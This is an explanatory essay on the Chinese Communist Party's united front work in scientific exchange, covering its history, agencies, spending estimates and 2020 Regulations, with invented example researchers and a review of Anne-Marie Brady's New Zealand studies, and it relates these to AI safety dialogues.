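# Chinese Communist Party United Front Work in Scientific and Technology Exchange, and Its Bearing on AI Safety Dialogues

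## What united front work is and who does it

United front work is the Chinese Communist Party's practice of winning over, organising and guiding people and groups outside the Party. They include private businesspeople, religious leaders, ethnic minorities, members of China's small legal parties, scientists and other intellectuals, students abroad, and Chinese communities in other countries. The United Front Work Department (UFWD) of the Party's Central Committee leads and coordinates the work. Much of it is open and routine, such as conferences, training courses, study tours and honorary posts, but some of it is covert.

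In the 1950s the US Central Intelligence Agency called united front work "a technique for controlling, mobilizing, and utilizing non-communist masses". Peter Mattis (2019), an American analyst of the Party, quoted that phrase to Congress and stressed that the dividing line is between the Party and everyone else, not between China and foreign countries. A physicist in Shanghai who never joined the Party is therefore an outsider, like a physicist in California.

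### From Lenin to Mao

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's United Front Work* (2023) traces united front work to Lenin's idea of allying temporarily with friends and lesser enemies against a greater enemy. In 1917 the Bolsheviks allied with smaller socialist factions while they fought for control of Russia, and once in power they took the method to China. Through most of the 1920s, Moscow directed the young Chinese Communist Party to ally with its much larger rival, the Kuomintang, according to ChinaFile's *Holding Sway*, a study of the UFWD's purchasing records. The historian Sergey Radchenko describes Stalin's plan as controlling a bigger party through a smaller one. The Kuomintang ended the alliance in the spring of 1927 by attacking the Communists. In 1936 the two parties allied again, under pressure from Moscow, to resist Japan.

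Mao Zedong wrote his best-known passage on the united front during this second alliance. Introducing a new internal Party journal in October 1939, he named the united front, armed struggle and Party building as the Party's three "magic weapons" for defeating its enemies, a phrase that became a slogan (Mao, 1939, in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*). In the same text, he reasoned that China's national bourgeoisie would join the fight against imperialism at certain times and to a certain extent, because foreign oppression hurt it too, but would waver and defect at other times. The Party should therefore keep the alliance going as long as it could and expect its membership to change. Mao warned against turning away available allies, but also against accommodating them so far that the Party lost its ideological, political and organisational independence. Even inside the alliance, the Party was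 to keep up a "peaceful" struggle against its partners.

Alex Joske points out in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2023) that Mao's "magic weapon" was the united front, meaning the alliance itself, and that writers often confuse it with the UFWD. Joske is an Australian researcher who has spent years mapping the organisations involved.

In a secret 1940 instruction quoted by ChinaFile, the UFWD told officials to keep a written record on each influential person they approached, covering finances, political activities, changes in thought, habits, character and social relationships. It warned that the work would become empty without such records. The practice has continued in digital form. In 2019, Beijing's Dongcheng district spent 1.4 million renminbi on a data platform for finding, cultivating and managing united front "talent".

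After 1956 Mao preferred class struggle and lost interest in united front work, though the leadership returned to it after each crisis. Deng Xiaoping restored its overseas side in 1977. Cheryl Yu's *Harnessing the People* (2026) shows how its purpose then changed with the country's needs. In the early decades of reform, officials courted Chinese communities abroad for trade and capital. Later, when Party leaders came to see economic and technological strength as the main arena of international competition, they wanted talent and knowledge. In 2000 Jiang Zemin added students to the list of target groups. Nearly 40,000 Chinese citizens a year were then going abroad to study, up from fewer than a thousand in 1978.

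Science agencies were involved well before that. In January 1986, the State Scientific and Technological Commission and the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent representatives to a UFWD forum on overseas united front work, as did the foreign ministry, the Propaganda Department and the police (Joske 2019, *The Central United Front Work Leading Small Group*).

### The expansion under Xi Jinping

The united front apparatus Xi Jinping took over in 2012 did not work well, and Party leaders admitted it. *The Third Magic Weapon* (Mattis and Joske 2019) quotes Xi's complaint that officials saw no great reward in doing united front work and no great trouble in neglecting it. The head of the United Front Work Department (UFWD), Ling Jihua, fell to Xi's anti-corruption campaign in December 2014.

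The overhaul began in 2015. In May, Xi addressed a Central United Front Work Conference, the first to carry "central" rank after 20 national conferences of lower status. In July, the Politburo approved a Central United Front Work Leading Small Group, a committee of senior officials that coordinates many ministries on united front work. Mao had headed a united front committee in 1939, and Xi's father, Xi Zhongxun, had led a similar group in 1986. As part of the overhaul, the Party also issued its first regulations on united front work, on a trial basis.

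In 2016, officials from 28 agencies formed 14 inspection teams and toured the country to check whether local bodies were carrying out the policy. Their stops included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University, which both have their own united front leading groups. Official media stopped mentioning the central group after the 2017 tours. In a 2019 paper, Joske inferred from the 2018 reforms that it still existed.

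Those reforms changed the organisation chart more than anything else had. In March 2018 the Central Committee put three state agencies under the UFWD: the State Ethnic Affairs Commission, the State Administration of Religious Affairs and the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office. The Overseas Chinese Affairs Office matters most for exchange with scientists abroad. Until then, a government office, the foreign ministry and a Party department had overlapping responsibilities for the diaspora. Afterwards the Party department was clearly in charge. The provinces followed quickly. Goh, Fritz and colleagues (2021) examined all 31 province-level foreign affairs offices and found that in a large majority of provinces the overseas Chinese office moved from foreign affairs to the UFWD at the end of 2018.

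Xi returned to the subject at a second central conference in July 2022, the centenary of the policy. In the official English text, *Bring Together All Chinese for China's Modernization and Rejuvenation* (Xi, 2026), he makes united front work a task for the whole Party and calls on officials to strengthen unity with intellectuals outside the Party, do more for patriots overseas, and widen the "circle of friends" who view China positively. The official translation softens his language. It calls the united front "an important means" for the Party to overcome adversity, while The Independent's *Xi Jinping says Communist Party needs to 'win hearts and minds'*, which quoted the state news agency Xinhua at the time, has "an important magic weapon" for overcoming the enemy. The official wording obscures how directly Xi was borrowing from Mao.

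### The bodies and whom they work on

The Hoover Institution's *Chinese Influence Operations Bureaucracy* reports that several bureaucracies carry out China's influence work abroad, each with its own clientele, and that no single organisation oversees all of it.

The UFWD has about a dozen bureaus, and most are responsible for a particular social group. One handles intellectuals outside the Party, including many scientists. Another, created in 2016, handles the "new social strata", roughly urban professionals such as lawyers, new-media workers and the staff of foreign companies. Others deal with private entrepreneurs, the minor parties, religious believers, ethnic minorities, Tibet, Xinjiang, and Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. Two cover Chinese people overseas. Provincial, city and district Party committees have their own united front departments, as do some universities. Provincial and municipal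 departments often supervise groups that operate abroad, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, and most Chinese embassies and consulates have UFWD personnel on staff. The department also manages the Western Returned Scholars Association, the national body for people who have returned from study or work abroad.

The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC) is an advisory assembly used for united front work aimed at elites. It gives seats to members of the minor parties and to prominent people in business, academia and religion, and holds a high-profile annual meeting. Its chairman, Wang Huning, is the fourth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee and has overseen all united front work since March 2023. Wang (2018) explains that the UFWD first selects the delegates, who do not win their seats in open elections. In the Sinopsis interview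 *Decoding united front work from Australia to Europe*, Joske judged that the seats seem in practice to reward and cultivate leading figures outside the Party. A scientist's CPPCC seat is therefore good evidence that united front officials vetted and approved that person, but much weaker evidence about who decides what the scientist says at a conference abroad.

The Party's International Department, also known in English as the International Liaison Department, handles relations with foreign political parties. It deals with more than 600 of them, in government and in opposition, across 160 countries or regions. The Chinese People's Association for Friendship with Foreign Countries (CPAFFC) works on foreign society more widely, managing sister-city and sister-state ties, friendship associations and contacts with foreign non-governmental organisations. High-level Party bodies supervise the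 CPAFFC, although its name suggests a citizens' group.

The propaganda system targets whole audiences. The Central Propaganda Department heads it and directs media, publishing, translation and cultural bodies, with the long-term aim of changing how people abroad think and talk about China. The system overlaps with united front work. For example, China News Service, the state outlet for Chinese people overseas, reports to the UFWD. Intelligence agencies, chiefly the Ministry of State Security, also adopt united front methods and use united front bodies as cover.

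### What the Party spends on it

The central UFWD does not publish a budget, so Ryan Fedasiuk added up more than 160 budget and expense reports from five kinds of organisation, at the central level and in all 31 province-level regions. The article appeared in China Brief (2020) and is also available from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The main reason for treating the five as one system is that heads and deputy heads of united front departments also hold leading posts in the other four.

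| Kind of organisation | Central budget | Regional budgets |
|---|---|---|
| United front work departments | not published | $283 million |
| Political consultative conferences | $131 million | $386 million |
| Ethnic and religious affairs bodies | $903 million (ethnic affairs only) | $293 million |
| Overseas Chinese and foreign affairs offices | $359 million | $226 million |
| Federations of industry and commerce | $19 million | $87 million |

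The total comes to at least $2.6 billion for 2019, though some of the figures are older, including the central Overseas Chinese Affairs Office's, which dates from 2017. About 23 per cent of the total, nearly $600 million, is attributed to work on foreigners and Chinese people overseas. That share is only a rough estimate, because Fedasiuk counted the whole budget of the overseas Chinese and foreign affairs offices (the fourth row of the table) rather than tracking money spent abroad. Those offices also train officials, receive visitors in China and enforce secrecy rules. If Goh and colleagues are right that most provinces had separated overseas Chinese affairs from foreign affairs by 2019, part of the row may be ordinary provincial diplomacy. The 23 per cent also leaves out whatever the other bodies spend overseas.

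The $2.6 billion total is also incomplete. It excludes the central UFWD's budget, which Fedasiuk puts at more than $400 million by assuming that the department takes the same share of spending at the centre (about 22 per cent) as local departments do in the provinces. The central religious affairs agency removed its budget documents from its website after the UFWD absorbed it, and some regions classify their figures. Dozens of smaller organisations are missing, including the federations of returnees that matter most for science. Fedasiuk therefore calls the estimate a floor, but that is true only if everything done by the bodies it covers counts as united front work, and a third of the money belongs to the State Ethnic Affairs Commission.

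Fedasiuk also writes that the sum exceeds the budget of China's foreign ministry. This seems true only of the ministry's own accounts. The South China Morning Post reported that China actually spent 51.41 billion yuan (about $8 billion) on foreign affairs in 2020, after a 16 per cent cut.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Analysts agree on most of these facts but disagree about how much of this activity to call united front work. The broad view owes a lot to Joske's report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, *The party speaks for you* (2020). It describes a "united front system" of dozens of Party and state agencies, centred on the UFWD and active in technology transfer, propaganda, foreign politics and even the management of multinational companies. In a summary for The Strategist, also titled *The party speaks for you* (2020), Joske argues that the familiar categories mislead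 people. Diplomats who see public diplomacy miss the covert side, while security officials looking for crimes overlook the open activity that makes them possible. He argues that a government that knows the whole structure can spot a network before anyone in it breaks the law.

Mareike Ohlberg of the German Marshall Fund defines united front work more narrowly in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2023). Ohlberg starts from the Party's own list of twelve target groups and finds that the principal target is citizens of the People's Republic, many of them living in China. The Party classes work on foreigners with no Chinese ties separately, as friendship or people-to-people diplomacy, and bodies such as CPAFFC and the International Department handle it. An older article on a Party website, which Ohlberg quotes, places foreign citizens of Chinese descent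 in both categories, as friends because they are foreigners and as relatives because of their ancestry.

Spending records support Ohlberg's view of where the emphasis lies. ChinaFile reviewed about 2,500 procurement notices and related documents from 2018 to 2023 and found local united front departments paying for at least 100 road projects, surveillance cameras at places of worship, and nearly a million renminbi's worth of equipment for a village snow park. Neil Thomas, a specialist in Chinese politics, told ChinaFile that the UFWD is primarily a domestic apparatus that also operates abroad. Procurement notices are more likely to record road projects than a private dinner with a visiting professor, so they are of little use in judging how much the overseas work achieves.

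The twelfth group on the Party's list weakens the narrow definition, because it covers anyone else the Party needs to "liaise and unite with", which could in principle include a foreign scientist with no connection to China. Sources also disagree about the bureaucratic boundaries. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission counts the International Department as part of the united front system and lists CPAFFC among organisations subordinate to the UFWD "and related organs", while Ohlberg assigns both to other lines of work. Joske is closer to Ohlberg here than the label "broad" suggests. The 2019 paper proposes using "united front work" only for activity that the united front system coordinates, and "united front tactics" for similar activity by everyone else.

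The choice of definition affects which scientific exchanges count as united front work. A machine-learning researcher who did a doctorate in the United States, returned to Beijing and never joined the Party is a target of united front work under any definition, as is a Chinese citizen studying in Toronto. An association of ethnic Chinese engineers in California is a mixed case, since some of its members are Chinese citizens and others are American. If CPAFFC invites a British computer scientist with no Chinese ties to Beijing, that is friendship work in Ohlberg's terms and united front work in the Commission's. If two laboratories write a paper together with no liaison body involved, the narrow definition excludes the collaboration, but whether it counts under the broadest ones is debatable.

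The same difficulty arises with policy meetings. A Track II dialogue is a meeting on policy questions between people who do not officially represent their governments. An AI safety dialogue is a Track II or scientific meeting about preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Under the narrow definition, such a meeting may include both Chinese scientists whom united front officials cultivate at home and foreigners who are outside united front work. Under the broad definition, the whole event can look like a united front activity because of the posts a few participants hold. Those posts are affiliations, meaning documented memberships or offices. Showing direction requires separate evidence that a Party body told someone what to do or say. A broader definition adds affiliations to the list but provides no further evidence of direction.

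That is a good reason to prefer the narrow definition, but the UFWD's absence from a meeting does not mean the Party is absent. Ohlberg is firm that any Chinese organisation's liaison with foreigners counts as political and requires Party oversight, whichever agency provides it. Mao's united front principles of building the broadest possible alliance and isolating the main enemy also guide friendship work, propaganda and other such work. In Ohlberg's reading, the main enemy at the global level is the United States.

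## What the Party's rules say about scientists and returnees

The Party's written rules for united front work are public. The CPC Central Committee's *中国共产党统一战线工作条例* (Regulations on United Front Work, 2020) has 61 articles in 14 chapters. Southeast University in Nanjing reprinted all 61 articles in its *学习资料汇编* (2021), a study pack for the university's Party committees.

The rules began as a trial version in May 2015. Suwa's *The United Front, and the Role of Overseas Chinese* reconstructs how officials drafted it. The Politburo Standing Committee asked for the rules around the turn of 2014, and the UFWD then set up a drafting group with eight other central departments. The drafters held 48 meetings with people from all 31 province-level regions. Suwa names seven of the eight departments, including the foreign ministry and the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office, and none of the seven is a science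 agency. The Party published the full text four months after it took effect, according to Xinhua's *China publishes regulation on CPC's united front work* (2015).

The UFWD began revising the rules in 2019. In Xinhua's *新时代统一战线工作的基本遵循*, an unnamed UFWD official describes research visits to 20 provinces and several rounds of comment before the Party issued the new version on 21 December 2020. Overseas work used to share a chapter with work on Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, but now shares one with overseas Chinese affairs. The 2020 version appears to be current. Xinhua's *CPC issues revised regulations on its working bodies* (2025) is about a different document with a similar name.

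These internal Party rules bind Party bodies and officials. Article 58 makes compliance part of officials' performance reviews, and Article 59 allows superiors to hold Party organisations and leading officials to account for breaches. No article penalises a scientist outside the Party who turns down an invitation. The rules are therefore evidence of how officials are supposed to deal with scientists, but not of how scientists respond.

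### The twelve groups

Article 5 lists the groups that fall within united front work:

1. members of the minor parties
2. prominent people with no party affiliation
3. intellectuals outside the Party
4. ethnic minorities
5. religious figures
6. private businesspeople
7. the new social strata
8. people who have gone abroad to study, including those who have returned
9. compatriots in Hong Kong and Macau
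10. compatriots in Taiwan and their relatives on the mainland
11. Chinese citizens settled abroad, those who have come back, and their relatives
12. other people with whom the Party needs to make contact and unite

The list sets the scope of the work, but a separate sentence after it restricts the targets, the people to be won over, to those outside the Party, and above all to the "representative persons" among them. For most groups, the scope and the targets are the same. They differ for the eighth group, because students and returnees may well be Party members.

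Article 9 gives the UFWD fifteen duties. The department must find, contact and cultivate representative persons and help place them in public posts. It also handles work on intellectuals outside the Party, leads all overseas united front work, and manages overseas Chinese affairs. The list does not include research or technology.

### Work inside universities and companies

Most scientists in China would encounter united front work through their employer. Under Article 10, Party committees at universities and research institutes with a heavy united front workload must set up a dedicated office. Other committees must assign the work to an existing office. Article 11 gives the head of a university's united front department a seat on the university's Party committee, normally on its standing committee.

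Under Article 17, these offices should give priority to looking after intellectuals in state bodies, state enterprises and public institutions who have senior professional titles, are academic leaders or key specialists, work in middle management or above, or have other notable achievements or influence. A professor who runs a large machine-learning group meets several of these criteria, but a new postdoctoral researcher probably does not qualify. The employer's Party committee is to strengthen these people's "ideological guidance", support their work and bring them into united front activities.

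Returnees also come under Article 18, which calls on officials to unite them widely, serve them warmly, guide them actively and put their abilities to use. The article describes the Western Returned Scholars Association as the Party's bridge to them. Provinces and large cities must have returnee organisations, and universities and institutes with many returnees may form their own. In a 2015 speech reprinted in Xi'an Jiaotong University's *中央统战工作会议精神学习材料*, Xi called people who study abroad a new focus of united front work. He endorsed their freedom to come and go, and wanted officials to encourage them either to return or to serve the country in other ways.

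Much of this is mundane in practice. In December 2025, the united front department of Liaoning Petrochemical University sent eleven lecturers with doctorates and overseas experience to Huludao, where they watched a promotional film about the city and offered ideas for the next five-year plan. The provincial returnee association and the city's united front department hosted them.

Article 31 places the managers and technical staff of private and foreign-invested companies, including engineers at private AI companies, in the "new social strata". Article 33 makes Party organisations in their neighbourhood, business park or company responsible for them. These rules are less detailed than those for universities and have no equivalent of Article 17's ranking by seniority.

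### How officials choose and monitor representative persons

Article 39 defines a "representative person" as someone who cooperates with the Party, has made a sizeable contribution and has some influence in society. Candidates must be politically firm, accomplished in their work and accepted by the public. Article 40 describes universities and research institutes as important bases for producing such people, and requires officials to look among returnees and students abroad as well. Training under Article 41 is mainly political but also includes practical experience in official posts.

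Appointments can follow. Article 44 reserves at least 60 per cent of the seats in political consultative conferences for people outside the Party, and Article 45 provides for such people to serve in university leadership, including as presidents. Article 48 requires officials to track representative persons' political conduct, thinking, performance, integrity and important changes in their personal affairs. Officials should pay special attention to these people's positions on "major questions of principle", which the article does not define.

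Tsinghua University's Party committee described its version of this system to the 2015 central conference, in a speech that Xi'an Jiaotong University also reprints. Tsinghua kept a database of representative persons and sorted candidates into those already in posts, those in reserve and the young. It followed people outside the Party who held national academic honours or places in the Thousand Talents Plan, a state scheme that pays overseas experts to work in China. The most promising received tailored training plans, and the university encouraged representative persons to speak out positively. The committee also planned to choose some talented young academics and develop them outside the Party. A leading Tsinghua scientist could therefore be a non-member because the Party planned it, so non-membership is not necessarily a sign of distance from the Party. The committee was presenting its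 work to national leaders, and the system may have worked less smoothly than the speech suggests.

### Five invented researchers

**Lin** took a doctorate in the United States, never joined the Party and is now a professor of machine learning in Beijing. The rules cover Lin more fully than any of the others, through the third and eighth groups of Article 5 and Articles 17 and 18. The university's Party committee must offer Lin ideological guidance and involve Lin in activities. If officials select Lin as a representative person, Lin is also subject to political training and to monitoring under Article 48. The rules do not cover what Lin may say at a conference abroad, or whether Lin must report a conversation with a foreign colleague. The only provision for involving people like Lin in diplomacy is Article 14, which lets Party leaders invite prominent independents to important foreign-affairs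 events. It is unclear whether the risks of advanced AI count as a "major question of principle".

**Zhao** also returned from abroad but is a Party member. The eighth group includes Zhao as a returnee, but the sentence limiting targets to people outside the Party excludes Zhao. The UFWD official's interview with Xinhua does not resolve this. The rules most likely mean that Zhao can join a returnee association and attend its events, but that officials have no need to win Zhao over because Party members are already obliged to obey the Party. Zhao may even do united front work. Article 8 tells members of a Party committee's leadership to take the lead in making friends outside the Party, so if Zhao sits on the institute's committee, lunch with Lin could count. A foreign host who checks participants only for united front posts would notice Lin's post but miss Zhao's closer tie to the Party.

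Gao is a Chinese citizen working at an AI laboratory in London. As a student, Gao belonged to the eighth group in Article 5. Gao would belong to the eleventh after settling in London, because that group includes *huaqiao*, which the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国归侨侨眷权益保护法* (1990) defines as Chinese citizens settled abroad. Article 37 directs officials to give both students and *huaqiao* ideological and political guidance, deepen their love of the country and their acceptance of the Party, and encourage *huaqiao* to take part in China's modernisation. Article 38 adds that officials should protect the lawful rights of *huaqiao* and guide them to obey local law and integrate into local society. The text does not specify which official would approach Gao in London, or what that official could ask about the laboratory's unpublished research.

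Tan is a Canadian computer scientist whose parents emigrated from Fujian. That makes Tan a *huaren*, a foreign citizen of Chinese descent, a term that does not appear in Articles 5, 37 or 38. Global Taiwan Institute's *Political Warfare Alert* reads Article 37 as covering people like Tan under "overseas united front work" and Article 38 as dealing with Chinese nationals. The wording gives little support for this distinction, since both articles refer to *huaqiao*, Chinese citizens living abroad. The best support is the character *deng* ("and others"), which follows the mention of *huaqiao* and students in Article 37. Mai's South China Morning Post article, *China's Communist Party targets Chinese abroad to rally support*, interprets the new rules as aimed at Chinese citizens.

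In practice, officials are less strict about citizenship. Suwa gives the example of Zhu Minshen, an Australian national and the principal of a private education institute in Australia. Zhu attended the 2014 session of the CPPCC, China's national political advisory assembly, as an overseas Chinese representative. By Zhu's account, the assembly had invited 399 such people, living in 62 countries, since 2001. Suwa points out that extending united front work to foreign nationals raises questions about interference in another country's sovereignty. Officials could clearly invite Tan to a similar event, but it is uncertain whether the Regulations require them to.

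Hughes is a British AI researcher with no Chinese family, citizenship or residence. No article of the Regulations names foreign scientists, so anyone who wants to apply them to Hughes has to rely on the twelfth group in Article 5 or on a clause about friendship in Article 37.

### How far the open-ended clauses stretch

The twelfth group probably does not include Hughes, although it has no nationality limit and Hughes is literally a person outside the Party. Article 2 defines the united front as an alliance of socialist workers, builders of socialism, patriots who support socialism, and patriots who support reunification and China's national rejuvenation. Hughes is none of these. The other eleven groups consist of people whom Beijing regards as Chinese, or at least as living within Chinese society, so the final catch-all is unlikely to cover everyone else in the world. The rules on representative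 persons also suggest a narrower reading, since they lead to public posts in China.

*United front work to support development* (Cui, 2021), an article in China Daily, offers some evidence for a wider reading. It describes the main function of the work as managing relations with elites outside the Party, including those with academic influence, "both within and outside China". But a newspaper summary has no legal force, and the same article refers to Chinese nationals at home and abroad as targets. Article 60 gives the UFWD the power to interpret the Regulations, so the department could adopt a wider reading without amending them. For now, the twelfth group does not order officials to cultivate Hughes, but those who want to can cite it.

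Article 37 calls for overseas united front work to serve as a bridge promoting friendship between China and foreign countries and to create a favourable international environment. This assumes contact with foreigners. The clause would cover encouraging Gao to introduce Hughes to colleagues in Beijing, or to speak well of Chinese research over dinner. But the people officials are told to guide are *huaqiao*, students "and others". Being part of the audience for this work does not bring Hughes under the provisions on finding, training and monitoring people.

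Xi (2024), in *完整、准确、全面贯彻落实关于做好新时代党的统一战线工作的重要思想*, summarizes his doctrine in twelve points. The point on overseas work likewise mentions compatriots overseas, returned overseas Chinese and their relatives. Xi mentions foreigners elsewhere in the same 2022 speech, where he asks for a wider circle of friends. That aim concerns China's reputation and does not add foreigners to the twelve groups in Article 5.

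No article orders anyone to collect technology covertly. The closest provisions are Article 37, which encourages joining in modernisation, and Article 38, which calls for pooling the wisdom of overseas Chinese. Those clauses would support inviting Gao to lecture in Shenzhen or take a job there, and officials have been open about that ambition. A summary in the CSET translation of the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office's *Report to the State Council on Work to Protect the Rights* (2018) lists recruiting scientific and technical talent among China's main priorities in dealing with Chinese people abroad.

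However, the Party would be unlikely to put covert orders in published rules, so the absence of such orders is weak evidence about covert practice. Global Taiwan Institute quotes Joske's finding that Zhou Enlai, the first premier of the People's Republic, favoured "nestling intelligence within the United Front". Case evidence is needed to determine whether anyone does this with AI research today, since it can't be determined from the Regulations.

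### How Chinese officials and scholars read the overseas mandate

To study how people inside the system write about this work, the political scientist Audrye Wong searched CNKI, a large Chinese database of academic publications, for terms such as "overseas united front" and "overseas Chinese affairs". Many of the writers in the results work at institutes of Marxism or socialism, and some have held united front posts, Wong reports in *How Beijing Thinks About Overseas Chinese and Foreign Influence*, published in The Asan Forum.

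They read the mandate more broadly than its text on one point that matters to Tan. Most treat *huaqiao* and *huaren* as one population for policy purposes. Li Haifeng, then director of the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office, acknowledged the difference in 2009 but placed both within the office's remit, while insisting that policy respect the host country's laws. This approach rests on an assumption, which Wong finds throughout the literature and in Xi's speeches, that Chinese ancestry and culture naturally produce loyalty to the Chinese nation. A few authors urge respect for the national loyalties of people who have become citizens elsewhere. Many more recommend integration because it makes the diaspora more useful, by lowering suspicion and putting people where they can improve China's image.

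Wong also finds that, over the past decade or so, the writers' goals have shifted from gaining investment and skills to using the diaspora to extend China's influence abroad, and that leaders have called on students to act as "grassroots ambassadors". Scientists are useful for this because they are prominent. Chen Yiping, a scholar at Jinan University, which the UFWD oversees, counts achievement in science or technology as one way to join the overseas elite that can explain China to foreigners. Read this way, the bridge clause is meant to draw on Gao and Tan's standing and contacts, and has little to do with the data on their laboratory's servers.

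These authors recommend patient methods. Kang Xiaoli suggests working through organisations that look non-governmental, to reduce local suspicion, and building cultural and hometown ties before turning to politics. Another author observes that people take part when it also serves their own interests. Nanjing's federation of returned overseas Chinese keeps in touch with 60 groups and more than 1,260 individuals abroad, choosing leaders for their political reliability, economic power and influence in the community.

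The same literature contains many complaints. In a 2020 article, Li Weimin, who had run a municipal united front department, wrote that provinces often worked separately and asked for better central coordination. Like several other writers, he also wanted better data on the diaspora, in his case to identify talented people and potential community leaders in cities such as New York and San Francisco. These requests suggest that officials did not have a complete picture of ethnic Chinese scientists abroad, although advocates tend to overstate what is lacking, and a local official may not know what data central agencies hold.

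Wong chose search terms about the diaspora, so the study cannot show how officials think about Hughes. The study also examines arguments and advice. An article in a united front journal may reflect policy, be meant to change it, or simply help its author get promoted.

Chen and two co-authors reject the foreign criticism of united front work. They accept that it helps keep the Party in power and shapes foreign policy, but deny that it turns overseas Chinese into agents. They quote the head of a hometown association in Singapore, who says Beijing makes no explicit political demands. Wong thinks this misses the point, because much of the influence comes from rewarding and amplifying people who already tend to agree with Beijing. If that is right, a researcher like Tan could be useful to the Party for years without receiving any instructions, so an investigator would find no orders.

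## Anne-Marie Brady's studies of New Zealand

The Regulations barely cover foreign scientists who have no Chinese ties, but the Party has had methods for handling such people since before it took power. Anne-Marie Brady, a political scientist at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch, has studied those methods for more than two decades, and New Zealand became her main case study.

Brady's *Making the Foreign Serve China* (2003) is a history of the Party's "foreign affairs" system, the offices and rules it uses to manage foreigners in China and Chinese people's contact with them. Much of this work concerned foreign experts, the teachers, translators and engineers whom Chinese institutions hired. Officials gave them better pay and housing than their Chinese colleagues, but kept them at a distance from ordinary Chinese life. Useful visitors got banquets, tours, honorary titles and meetings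 with leaders. Officials treated access to people and places as a favour they could withdraw. Guests might feel obliged to return the hospitality, or might hold back criticism without being asked because they feared losing access.

In Ohlberg's terms this is friendship work, and it would apply to Hughes, the invented British researcher whom the Regulations leave out. The book's title comes from a slogan of Mao's. Brady pointed out in *Magic Weapons* (2017) that Xi Jinping used the same slogan at a propaganda conference in 2013.

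### Four categories of influence

Brady released *Magic Weapons* through the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, five days before New Zealand's September 2017 general election. The paper sorts the Party's influence work under Xi into four categories and lists the agencies and policies in each.

| Category | Main bodies | Policies that touch science and scholarship |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding Chinese communities abroad so that they serve Chinese foreign policy | Overseas Chinese Affairs Office, UFWD, foreign ministry, Ministry of State Security | Supervising students and visiting scholars through student associations |
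| Co-opting foreigners through personal, party and business ties | International Department, CPAFFC, Ministry of State Security, state companies | Expenses-paid conferences; partnerships with foreign universities, which may open access to military technology |
| Spreading the Party's message worldwide | Xinhua, state broadcasters, State Council Information Office | Funding think tanks and research centres; attaching censorship rules to academic publishing deals |
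| Building a China-centred economic bloc through the Belt and Road Initiative | National Development and Reform Commission, foreign ministry, state companies | Founding think tanks on the initiative; training foreign officials |

Brady uses "united front work" almost as a synonym for political influence, so all four rows count under her definition, although the UFWD appears by name only in the first. Ohlberg's narrower definition would exclude most of the other three. The categories work best as a checklist.

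New Zealand is small but useful to Beijing. It belongs to the Five Eyes, the US-led intelligence-sharing group, and claims territory in Antarctica. Its open farmland has also served as a launch site for near-space balloons, and near-space research has uses in long-range missile work.

Brady's evidence is most detailed on organisations of ethnic Chinese residents, a community of about 200,000 in a population of 4.5 million. She says the Peaceful Reunification of China Association of New Zealand, founded in 2000, comes directly under the UFWD. It raises money and votes for sympathetic candidates, and groups of its kind organise counter-protests when Chinese leaders visit. The national Chinese students' association has a less obvious connection to its parent organisation in China because the two share a Chinese name but have different English names. Brady (2021) reports in *Magic Weapons and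 Foreign Interference in New Zealand* that Chinese sources describe the association as "under the correct guidance" of China's representatives in New Zealand. An open acknowledgement of guidance is better evidence of direction than a membership list, but it concerns how the association behaves and is not evidence of what a member does in a laboratory.

Brady writes that officials most want overseas communities to support Chinese policy spontaneously. A lack of instructions therefore does little to show a lack of influence, as in Wong's account of influence through rewards. Brady's argument depends on other evidence, such as funding, appointments and meetings with officials. She has a good deal of this evidence for community groups and much less for scientists.

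It is also unclear how far the findings apply elsewhere. Brady calls New Zealand a "very representative" small state, yet reports that a Chinese ambassador held it up as a model for other Western countries. In *China in Xi's "New Era"*, Brady (2018) describes it as an apparent "test zone". She also finds that New Zealand governments courted Beijing without needing pressure. New Zealand therefore shows what the Party can achieve with a willing host, but is a poor guide to how often this happens. The framework spread despite these limits, and the Government of Canada's *Fingers in all pots* repeats the four categories.

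### Universities, companies and the military

In July 2020 Brady submitted *Holding a Pen in One Hand, Gripping a Gun in the Other*, a paper on research and business links, to a parliamentary inquiry into foreign interference. In it, Brady, Lulu and Pheloung (2020) argue that China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) uses civilian partnerships to acquire foreign technology. Jichang Lulu is the pseudonym of a translator and blogger based in Europe, whose early essay on *Magic Weapons* appeared in China Heritage's *The Battle Behind the Front* (2017). Sam Pheloung was Brady's graduate student.

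They worked mainly from open sources: Chinese university and company websites, state media, theses, joint papers, grant and award notices, company records and the New Zealand press. The text has nearly 350 endnotes. Joske supplied a list of 70 papers that New Zealand scientists wrote with partners at PLA-affiliated universities between 1998 and 2020, including 16 from 2018 and nine from 2019.

Brady and colleagues compare this with 1,779 American papers and calculate about eight papers per university in New Zealand against one in the United States. The comparison exaggerates the gap because all eight of New Zealand's universities do research, while many of the 1,200 American institutions do very little. Per person, New Zealand's rate is still roughly two and a half times the American one.

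The paper uses "PLA-linked" for institutions with quite different ties to the PLA. The National University of Defence Technology (NUDT) belongs to the PLA. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an comes under a civilian ministry but does a great deal of weapons research. The paper lists Xidian University, a partner of Otago and of Victoria University of Wellington, largely because the PLA founded it. Brady and colleagues accept that most scientific partnerships with China are benign.

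Their best-documented university case is at Massey, where scientists signed an agreement in 2017 for iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company with a licence for military equipment, to fund a professorship. The AI researcher who took the post was also the international supervisor of at least seven NUDT doctoral students. The five who had graduated all worked at PLA universities. A senior NUDT collaborator appeared as chief scientist on a military expert group for unmanned systems, and NUDT, in an application for a teaching award, described its graduate programme as supplying specialists for unmanned combat forces.

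These records show that a New Zealand academic helped to train PLA researchers, which benefits the PLA however the joint papers were used. Any claim that this led to better weapons is an inference. The joint work dealt with how vehicles recognise their surroundings and navigate, which matters for both military vehicles and civilian self-driving cars. The paper does not trace any method from Massey into a PLA vehicle, and its authors could not establish the exact status of a military laboratory in the same NUDT department.

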